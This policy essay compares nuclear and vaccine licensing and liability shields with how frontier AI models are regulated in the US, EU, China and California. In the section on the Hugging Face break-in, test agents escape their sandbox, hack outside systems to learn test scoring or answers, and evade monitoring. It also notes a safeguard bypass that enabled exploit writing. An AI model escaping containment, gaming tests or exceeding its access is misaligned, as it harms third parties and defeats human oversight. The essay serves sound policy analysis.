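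Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, did not believe that regulators would behave this way. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant." No agency wants to be responsible for a finished plant that never runs. His objection applies to any license that a company seeks late in a project. A refusal would waste so much money that the threat of one should be powerful, but for the same reason the company may doubt that the agency would carry it out.

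Fermi 1 started its first chain reaction in August 1963 and got its license for high power in December 1965. On October 5, 1966, while operators were raising the power, a zirconium plate came loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down by hand, and the NRC's *Fermi* reports no abnormal releases of radiation to the environment. The nuclear engineer Touran (2022) writes that the plate was part of a safety feature the company had installed in 1959 to make a severe accident less harmful.

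Brooks had worried about details like this, but the accident does not prove that the AEC was wrong to issue the permit. The reactor was at only about 30% of full power, because the AEC allowed the company to raise power only in steps, and nobody outside the plant was hurt. One accident without casualties can't show whether the risk of a much worse one was acceptable.

The plant restarted in 1970 after nearly four years of investigation and repairs. It closed after the AEC refused to extend its license in August 1972, according to Nave's *Fermi I Breeder Reactor*. By then, sixteen years had passed since the first permit, and the plant's fuel was nearly used up.

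The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later added an alternative that partly addresses Douglas's objection. A company can now apply for a combined license to build and operate a reactor, which means settling most design questions before it spends the money to build. Brennan had allowed two stages so that companies could learn during construction, and the combined license gives them less freedom to do so.

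### A vaccine's path through the FDA

A vaccine maker needs the FDA's permission much earlier, before it gives anyone an experimental dose. It sends in its laboratory and animal results, a description of how it makes the vaccine, and a plan for the trial. The FDA then has thirty days to object. If it says nothing, the trial can go ahead, which is an exception to the rule that the company has to wait for approval. The FDA can still halt the trial at any later point.

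The first trials of a vaccine usually involve a few dozen healthy adults and look for obvious harm and signs of an immune response. The next involve hundreds of people and help the company choose a dose. The final trials involve thousands, some of whom get a placebo or an existing vaccine, and test whether the new vaccine prevents disease. Nuclear regulators couldn't run a thousand reactors to measure how often they melt down, so they had to rely on calculations, small experiments and expert opinion.

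If the trials go well, the company applies for a license. The FDA reviews the data, inspects the factory, and often asks a panel of outside experts to vote in public. The panel's advice, like the reactor committee's, isn't binding. The inspection matters because a well-designed vaccine can still be made badly, as Cutter's polio vaccine was in 1955.

For many vaccines, the FDA also checks every batch. According to the FDA's *Lot Release*, the company and the agency agree during the review on the tests each batch must pass, and the FDA plans its own confirmatory tests. After licensing, the company must submit its test results for each batch, generally with samples. According to an FDA training session for manufacturers, the company can't distribute the batch until the agency releases it. The agency exempts some products and asks only for occasional samples of others. Under *SOPP 8408.3*, its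 internal procedure for this work, the FDA can require samples for its own testing whenever it thinks this is necessary for safety, purity or potency.

The AEC decided only once or twice whether a reactor could start, whereas the FDA decides again with every batch. If the FDA loses confidence in a factory, it can hold up the next shipment while leaving the license in place. This harms the company and the public much less than closing the factory would, so the company has more reason to believe the FDA will do it.

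### Inspection and surveillance after approval

A license does little for safety if the agency never checks on the licensee afterward. *Public Law 703* (1954), the original Atomic Energy Act, gave the AEC power to issue, modify and revoke licenses. Inspection in the early years could be informal. Harold Price, who ran the AEC's licensing division, told the commissioners that he did not care if a company kept its fuel records on the back of an envelope, "just so he has them and we can come and look at them." He trusted companies to guard the fuel because it was worth more than gold. Strauss pointed out that this would not deter an enemy who wanted to make a bomb, but the rule was adopted.

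The NRC relies less on self-interest. It stations inspectors full time at every operating nuclear plant, and they can enter the control room without an invitation. It can also close a plant. On March 31, 1987, it ordered the two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Neither ran again until 1989. A lawsuit could not have shut them down, because no accident had happened and nobody had a claim for damages.

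Factory inspections can't detect a side effect that strikes one infant in several thousand, so vaccine regulators also depend on surveillance. Since 1990 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of illness after vaccination. Anyone can file a report, and the law requires health workers and manufacturers to report certain events. The system costs little to run and collects reports quickly, but the reports don't show whether the vaccine caused the illness, and many cases go unreported. The CDC therefore also works with large health plans that link vaccination records to medical records. Researchers can use the linked records to compare how often vaccinated and unvaccinated people fall ill.

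The system faced a hard test in 1999 with RotaShield, Wyeth's infant vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhea. The FDA had licensed it on August 31, 1998. Some infants in the trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside another and blocks it. The CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that, across 27 trials of several similar vaccines, there were five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 who got a placebo. Even if the vaccines were harmless, chance would produce a split at least that uneven almost four times in ten, so the trials were too small to settle whether the vaccines caused intussusception.

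The CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) recorded that by July 7, 1999, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) had received 15 reports of intussusception in infants given the rotavirus vaccine. These reports were not clear evidence that the vaccine was the cause. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, according to the CDC's announcement that month, and unvaccinated infants were getting intussusception at a rate of about 45 per 100,000 a year. At that rate, about 13 infants would have fallen ill by coincidence in the week after a dose.

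The CDC was worried because VAERS normally misses many cases and because an early comparison also suggested that the vaccine raised the risk. That comparison, based on very few cases, put the rate in the week after vaccination at about 314 per 100,000 a year, seven times the rate in unvaccinated infants. On July 16, nine days after the date of the VAERS count, the CDC recommended that doctors stop using the vaccine while it investigated. Pausing would do little harm because the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

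Two larger investigations, one across many states and the other in health plans, later found a real risk of one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. On October 22 the CDC's advisory committee on vaccines withdrew its recommendation of RotaShield. Wyeth took the vaccine off the market.

Each infant was supposed to get three doses, so 1.5 million doses meant at least 500,000 infants. At the CDC's estimated rate, that many infants would have had at least 50 extra cases. VAERS had received reports of only 15, including any the vaccine didn't cause. The reports alerted officials to the problem, but they needed the medical records to find out how serious it was. It also helped that intussusception is a distinct condition that usually brings a child to a hospital, and that doctors already knew roughly how common it was. Regulators of other products may lack these two advantages.

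Officials stopped the use of the RotaShield vaccine less than eleven months after licensing it, without using any of their legal powers over the license. The CDC, which does not license vaccines, could only advise doctors to stop giving it, and they did. Wyeth, the manufacturer, then withdrew it voluntarily. The FDA's power to suspend the license may have influenced Wyeth, but the company also had little reason to keep selling a vaccine that the CDC no longer recommended.

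This caution left the United States without a rotavirus vaccine until 2006. The makers of the next two vaccines each tested theirs on more than 60,000 infants, largely to rule out the same side effect.

### Did the regulator have to come first?

Vaccine licensing began eighty-four years before the manufacturers' liability shield. In nuclear power, the gap was only three years, from August 1954 to September 1957, and the AEC had almost no record of licensing reactors by the end of it. It issued its first operating license for a privately owned reactor, a small General Electric plant in California, in August 1957, one month before Congress capped the industry's liability.

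No one planned this order in either case. The lawmakers who began licensing vaccines in 1902 could not have foreseen the lawsuits of the 1980s. In nuclear power, the government owned everything until 1954. Once it let companies own reactors, it needed a way to control them, and the companies soon found that they could not buy enough insurance.

Both shields relied on licensing rules that already existed. Price-Anderson attached its insurance requirement to the reactor license, and the Vaccine Act's presumption in favor of compliant manufacturers depended on FDA rules. A shield written before the regulator exists has to define compliance some other way, perhaps as keeping the company's own promises.

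The timing also gave Congress bargaining power. In March 1957 a General Electric executive, Francis McCune, told the Joint Committee that his company would stop work on the Dresden reactor in Illinois if the indemnity bill failed that session. His threat put pressure on Congress, but it also showed how much the industry wanted the bill. Anderson's reforms became law because they were attached to that bill, which the AEC wanted too. Like the indemnity law, the Vaccine Act strengthened the regulator as well as protecting manufacturers. It gave the government power to order the recall of a dangerous batch, backed by fines of up to $100,000 a day, and it created the reporting duties that VAERS now serves.

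An industry that already has a liability shield has less reason to accept new rules. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, but it didn't assign any agency to license them or set safety conditions. Thirty years later, no agency does this. This is imperfect evidence, because constitutional free speech protections would have made a licensing agency for websites very hard to create anyway.

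Congress can recover some bargaining power by giving a shield an expiry date. Price-Anderson originally lasted ten years, and lawmakers used renewals to win better terms for victims, including a waiver of legal defenses in 1966 and contributions from reactor owners in 1975.

A single law could also create both the shield and the regulator, provided the shield did not take effect until the regulator was ready. Similarly, the Vaccine Act's compensation program could not start until Congress had passed a tax to pay for it, which took another year. A law could delay an AI shield until, for example, an agency had hired its inspectors and published its first safety conditions. Lawmakers would have to specify what counts as ready and resist pressure to start early. The AEC would have passed most tests of readiness when the Fermi 1 application arrived, because it had staff, rules and an expert committee.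 But it issued the permit with the committee's safety questions still open, partly to avoid delaying the program.

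## What AI bodies can require or block today

A frontier model needs no license in the United States, unlike a new reactor or vaccine. Several public bodies can still act against a dangerous model, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force two models off the market. The table lists what some of these bodies can do.

| Body | Demand information | Test before release | Refuse release | Inspect | Order withdrawal | Fine |
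|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No | By agreement | No | By agreement | No | No |
| UK AISI | No | By agreement | No | By agreement | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Not as a condition of release | No | Can evaluate a model, including its source code | Yes, within the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | Yes, for many public services | Yes, in practice, for the same services | Yes | Can suspend a service | Yes, under other laws |
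| US Commerce Department (export controls) | About exports | No | Only where foreigners would get access | Export records | Only for foreigners' access | Yes |
| California | Reports, and subpoenas in an investigation | No | No | No | Only through a court | Up to $1 million per violation of its frontier AI law |

### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, gets access to models through agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not cover other frontier developers. By May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also had testing agreements. The department removed the section of its website about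 these agreements that month without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

If CAISI finds that a model is dangerous, it can tell the developer and other officials, but they have no legal duty to heed the warning, as Transformer points out. Congress has not written the center's responsibilities into law, so a future commerce secretary could drop them.

UK AISI has no more legal power than CAISI, but it seems to have found more vulnerabilities. The safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic for its Mythos and Fable models, list several that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Developers have good reasons to let such institutes test their models. The testers are experts who work for free, and they may find flaws before criminals do.

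Another reason for developers to accept outside testing is that it may help them in court. A developer sued for negligence can offer the tests as evidence that it took reasonable care, and one that had turned testers away would have to explain why. A liability shield would weaken or remove this reason, so developers might become less willing to agree to testing just when the public had to rely on it more.

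### Europe and China

The EU AI Office has most of the powers that CAISI lacks. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2025, and allowed the European Commission to start enforcing them a year later. The strictest duties apply to models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

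The Commission, working through the AI Office, can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses or supplies misleading information.

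The maximum fine of 3% of annual sales would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in sales. In the earlier worked example, a developer protected by a $10 billion damages cap saved $250 million by skipping a precaution. A $600 million fine would deter that developer if it thought there was at least a 42% chance of having to pay. Inspectors would still find that hard to achieve, but it is easier than the 68% needed with a fine of $1 million a day for a year.

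If a developer offers to take precautions against a serious risk, the Commission can also make that offer legally binding. By contrast, the voluntary pact that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made with the White House in September 2026 is only "morally binding," in President Trump's words. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised internal controls, outside evaluations and a board committee to review progress.

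European officials cannot require a developer to get their approval before releasing a model. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the criteria for the strictest duties, but it can release the model without waiting for a reply. Officials therefore might not examine a dangerous model until people are already using it. Even if they then ordered the developer to withdraw the model, the developer could keep selling it in the United States.

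China comes closest to requiring permission before release. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim rules on generative AI, which took effect that August. A company offering the public a service that could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, officials test the service, and the company can't release it until they accept the registration. They had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. Officials can also inspect a service later, ask where its training data came from, and suspend it.

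China's registration system covers AI services rather than models, and it mainly regulates their output, including on politics. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer could therefore train a very dangerous model and use it in its own laboratory without registering it. American and British tests of Kimi K3 also showed that the system does not reliably produce models that resist misuse. But it shows that a government can make hundreds of AI services wait for approval without stopping the industry.

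### How the Commerce Department blocked Mythos and Fable

The American government's strongest action against a frontier developer relied on laws written to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two models it had just released. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic would need a license before it let any foreign person use the models anywhere in the world. This applied even to its own foreign employees in the United States.

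According to press reports, the letter followed a warning from an American company. Researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that people could use to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter relied on two legal powers. The department can put interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. It can also require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

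Mayer Brown's lawyers considered both uses new. Earlier export rules for AI had covered a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but the department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to such remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department did not yet have this power. The letter also covered every foreigner, although the military intelligence rules name particular countries.

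Outsiders could not easily check the department's reasoning. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined the case for it. Representative Sam Liccardo wrote to Lutnick on June 18 about a "significant new application" of these powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

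Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, went to court, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal authority. Arguing merely that the decision was unreasonable would have had little chance, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court.

The department then lifted the license requirement in stages. On June 26 it dropped the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards," but he did not elaborate. On June 30 he lifted the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News'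 *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved customers. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). According to sources cited by Tom's Hardware, Lutnick also called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and warned him not to release the model without approval.

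OpenAI agreed to the request and released the model to a few approved customers on June 26. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes an informal process in which OpenAI sent the government names and officials gave feedback.

OpenAI rated the model below critical for cyber risk under its own rules. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, its strongest version, Sol, had found the beginnings of an attack but had not produced one that worked. A source told Axios that the government was worried because the model seemed about as capable as Mythos. The developer and the government were therefore using different thresholds, and no law or published standard settled which one should apply.

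CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in which OpenAI made many changes. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the limited release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

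CAISI may have had less influence over these decisions than its testing suggests. Transformer describes its part in all three as peripheral.

### The voluntary framework

To dispute the report, the White House official cited Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump had signed on June 2. The order gave security agencies sixty days to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials can help choose the partners.

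Under the order, the government gets at most thirty days to review a model, and the developer can skip the review or release the model regardless of what officials find. The FDA also has thirty days to review a planned vaccine trial, but it can stop the trial.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or clearance. This is narrower than the official's claim to Axios that the order rules out mandatory licensing. Officials can't rely on that section to require licenses, but another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) also noted that the ban on licensing does not address export controls. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic ten days later was consistent with the order's wording, though hardly with its spirit.

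The administration announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework. It did not release the document, the tests it would use or the date when companies would begin using it, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

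There is good reason to keep some of the tests secret, since a list of the attacks that worry the NSA would help attackers. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It suggests giving the assessment to research centers that the government already funds and that don't depend on AI companies for money. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since nobody outside the process can tell why one company gets early access to a model and another doesn't.

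The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if large developers don't participate, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order already has one gap, because it tests only for cyber skills. A model that could help someone design a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might not be covered.

### Was this licensing?

Critics thought the government was licensing models without admitting it. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the arrangement "effectively a backdoor licensing regime." Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" regime without consistent rules.

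The description is almost literally true of Anthropic. From June 12 to June 30, the company could not legally give foreigners access to Fable 5 without a license, and a willful violation of export control law can bring up to twenty years in prison. Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans, but it had no quick way to identify them. OpenAI never received such an order, so it could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. But it had just seen what happened to Anthropic and also had many foreign customers, so it was difficult to refuse a request from the same government two weeks later.

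These decisions were also quick. The Commerce Department acted soon after Anthropic released its models, whereas the AEC took almost seven months to grant a provisional permit for Fermi 1. By the end of June, officials had found some options short of a full shutdown. Approved organizations could use Mythos 5 again, and GPT-5.6 was available to a few customers.

Even so, this improvised licensing could not support a liability shield. The nuclear and vaccine shields could build on licensing rules because companies could learn what the agency required and show that they had complied. An AI developer can't do that if the standard is unpublished or differs from one model to the next. If a victim sued, a court would have no way to decide whether the developer had earned its protection.

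Export controls are also aimed at foreigners' access to technology. They would be poorly suited to a model that gave Americans deadly medical advice, or one that caused an accident inside its developer's laboratory. They also don't provide for regular inspections of a developer's safety testing. And if a court decided that using a model over the internet is not an export, the government would lose most of its control over models that developers keep on their own computers.

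### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law written for frontier developers. It requires the largest of them to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it.

Some information goes only to the state. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk, and must report "critical safety incidents." They normally have fifteen days to report an incident. The office collects these reports but can't test a model or order a developer to change it.

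Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal publication. Employees who report dangers can sue to enforce their protections, but they can win only court orders and attorneys' fees. The law gives members of the public harmed by a model no right to sue, so they must rely on ordinary tort law.

A $1 million penalty is tiny compared with the cost of serious precautions. The developer in the worked example saved $250 million by skipping one, so the state would have to prove 250 violations to take away the gain. The law may do more good through publicity, since a developer that breaks its own published promises gives customers, journalists and opposing lawyers something to use against it. But the law sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer can comply by writing an undemanding framework and following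 it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

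### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Some of them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

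None of the powers over a model's release would have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing. Regulators of reactors and vaccines act earlier, before a reactor is built or the first experimental dose is given.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarizes the investigations that OpenAI and Hugging Face each made of their own systems. OpenAI admitted in an August 26 report that its models had got around the controls separating them from the internet, and had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. It promised more isolated testing, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Hugging Face concluded that the agents, which had accessed five customer datasets, were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

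METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a slightly different conclusion about the motive. The agents seemed mainly to want to know how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This difference matters for preventing a repeat, because locking up the answers would not stop agents that want something else. The second investigation was therefore useful, but METR has no legal powers and could examine OpenAI's internal records only with OpenAI's permission.

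Some of the most damaging information came out through the press. Duball describes a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before the break-in. Those emails would matter a great deal in a negligence case.

No federal agency investigates AI accidents the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, with the power to demand evidence and a duty to report its findings. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped from test environments, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things. Their letter, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, asks the administration to ensure that federal bodies can test models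 independently.

SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report the break-in to California. Under the law, a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone, and nobody reported any injuries at Hugging Face. The definition also covers catastrophic harm, which generally means more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test that went wrong meets that description.

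Bonta had other ways to investigate. He opened an inquiry in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on September 30. OpenAI had also made binding security commitments to him in 2025 in return for his approval of its corporate restructuring, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. The commitments included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. California got this leverage because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure, and the state can't count on the same opportunity with other developers.

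On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 to the public. The larger number came out because an official with legal powers was investigating. OpenAI may have used a narrower definition in public, and no court has yet tested the allegation.

The lawsuit relies on two broad laws that were not written for AI. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that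 every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Both could be right, but if the whole industry has the problem, rules that apply to every developer would address it much better than a lawsuit against one.

Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing. At that rate, 100,000 violations would add up to $250 million. A count that high is possible because courts can treat every misleading message to a customer as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

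Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, and he wants a judge to order it to change them. Such an order could work much like the conditions on a license. A judge could require certain safeguards during testing, for example, and punish OpenAI for contempt if it ignored them. But the judge would have no technical staff or established standard to help decide what counts as adequate security. The process is also slow. Bonta filed the suit four months after the break-in, and OpenAI can contest it for years while training new models.

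A legal advocacy group and a law firm have also brought a class action against OpenAI over the break-in. Duball reports that they accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and argue that the company is responsible even if the agents acted on their own.

A federal liability shield could end the class action. A shield limited to claims for damages might not affect Bonta's suit, which seeks penalties and a court order. A broader law that overrode state regulation of AI could stop his suit and override SB 53 as well. California's subpoena would then have no clear federal replacement, because neither CAISI's agreements nor Executive Order 14409 lets anyone demand a developer's records of an accident.

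## Safety conditions that can be tested

An agency with the power to demand a developer's records would still need to know what to look for, and a rule that a model must be "safe" would be too vague to guide it. Nuclear and vaccine regulators took decades to turn such words into measurable criteria, and they licensed products in the meantime.

### Reactors

Six months before Congress capped nuclear liability, the government published its first estimate of the harm a severe reactor accident might cause. For the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), Brookhaven National Laboratory modeled a hypothetical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. The site was 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE. In the worst case, the accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion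 of property damage, more than twelve times the liability cap that Congress set that September.

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC polled experts, who put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability. The expected damage from a reactor was $7,000 a year if the chance was one in a million, but $700,000 if it was one in ten thousand. Only a few power reactors existed, so nobody could tell from experience which figure was closer, and an inspector could not tell by walking around a plant.

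Brookhaven updated the study in the mid-1960s, when reactors were larger. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new figures as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage. The AEC did not release them until 1973.

The AEC's licensing method did not require the probability of an accident. The company and the AEC's staff agreed on the worst accident they considered believable, called the maximum credible accident, and the company showed that its neighbors would be reasonably safe if it happened. In most designs, this accident was a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. The AEC's 1962 siting rule set numerical limits for "reasonably safe." A person standing at the edge of the plant's land for the first two hours should receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. An American receives about 25 rem of radiation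 from natural sources in 80 years.

The company could assume that the fuel had melted, and that all of the radioactive gases, half of the iodine and 1% of the solids had escaped into the containment building, the sealed shell around the reactor. It did not have to work out how the accident would unfold. The dose at the fence then depended on the reactor's power, the weather, the distance, and how fast the building leaked. Inspectors could check the leak rate by pumping air into the building and measuring how much got out.

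Distance and containment could partly replace each other. Under a rule of thumb from 1950, a reactor without containment needed empty land around it for a radius, in miles, of *R* = 0.01 × √*P*, where *P* is its heat output in kilowatts. Brookhaven's hypothetical reactor would have needed about 7 miles in every direction, or 157 square miles. The AEC often accepted less than a mile for reactors with a containment building.

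By the mid-1960s, companies were ordering larger reactors that would produce around 3,000 megawatts of heat. In 1966 the AEC's advisory committee and staff recognized that if the fuel in a reactor that size melted, it might break through the containment building. The AEC kept licensing large reactors, but it now relied much more on preventing meltdowns.

That required rules about the inside of the reactor. The AEC proposed its first general design criteria in 1965 and adopted a final version in 1971. One requires, roughly, that a reactor's physics tend to counteract a rapid rise in power, the property the advisory committee had wanted proof of at Fermi 1. Another requires protection systems to keep working after any single failure. At the end of 1973 the AEC also set limits for emergency cooling, including a maximum temperature of 2,200°F for the metal tubes that hold the fuel.

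An inspector can check a temperature against the 2,200°F limit, but companies calculated their temperatures with computer models of an accident that no one had seen. In small tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water had run out through the broken pipe instead of reaching the mock core. The government did not try the experiment on a small working reactor until December 1978, when the fuel stayed much cooler than the models had predicted. The rule turned out to be cautious, though the AEC could not have known this when writing it.

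### The Reactor Safety Study

Opponents of nuclear power kept quoting WASH-740. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC, called the report an "albatross around our necks," and the agency wanted a study that included the probabilities of accidents. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study from 1972.

Rasmussen's team broke each accident into steps and estimated the chance of each step. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment fails one time in 10. Multiplying these gives one large release in 10 million years. This calculation can mislead because the steps may share a cause. In March 1975, while the team was finishing its work, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. The fire disabled several emergency systems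 at once.

The final study, published by the NRC in October 1975, put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also estimated that other accidents and disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. According to a footnote, this comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. It therefore left out cancers that appear years later, which could be most of the deaths from a radiation release.

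In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the NRC that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not say whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, and the meltdown at Three Mile Island happened two months later. American power reactors had run for a total of roughly 500 years by then, so if the yearly chance of a meltdown was 1 in 20,000 per reactor, the chance of one happening so soon was only about 2.5%. That casts doubt on the estimate, but one accident can't prove it wrong.

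The study was much better at finding weak points than at calculating the total risk. It had warned that small leaks and operators' mistakes could be more dangerous than the huge pipe break that the licensing rules focused on, and Three Mile Island was an accident of that kind. About half the fuel melted, but the containment building, though designed for a different accident, held nearly all of the radioactive material.

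### Vaccines

Vaccine regulators had an easier job because they could test the product itself. From the late 1940s, American whooping cough vaccine had to pass a potency test in mice. A laboratory vaccinated groups of mice with different doses, injected live bacteria into their brains two weeks later, counted the survivors, and compared the result with a reference vaccine. British trials later found that vaccines with higher scores in mice also protected children better, which justified using the test. But the test did not measure rare side effects, and regulators needed different tests for the gentler vaccine that later replaced this one.

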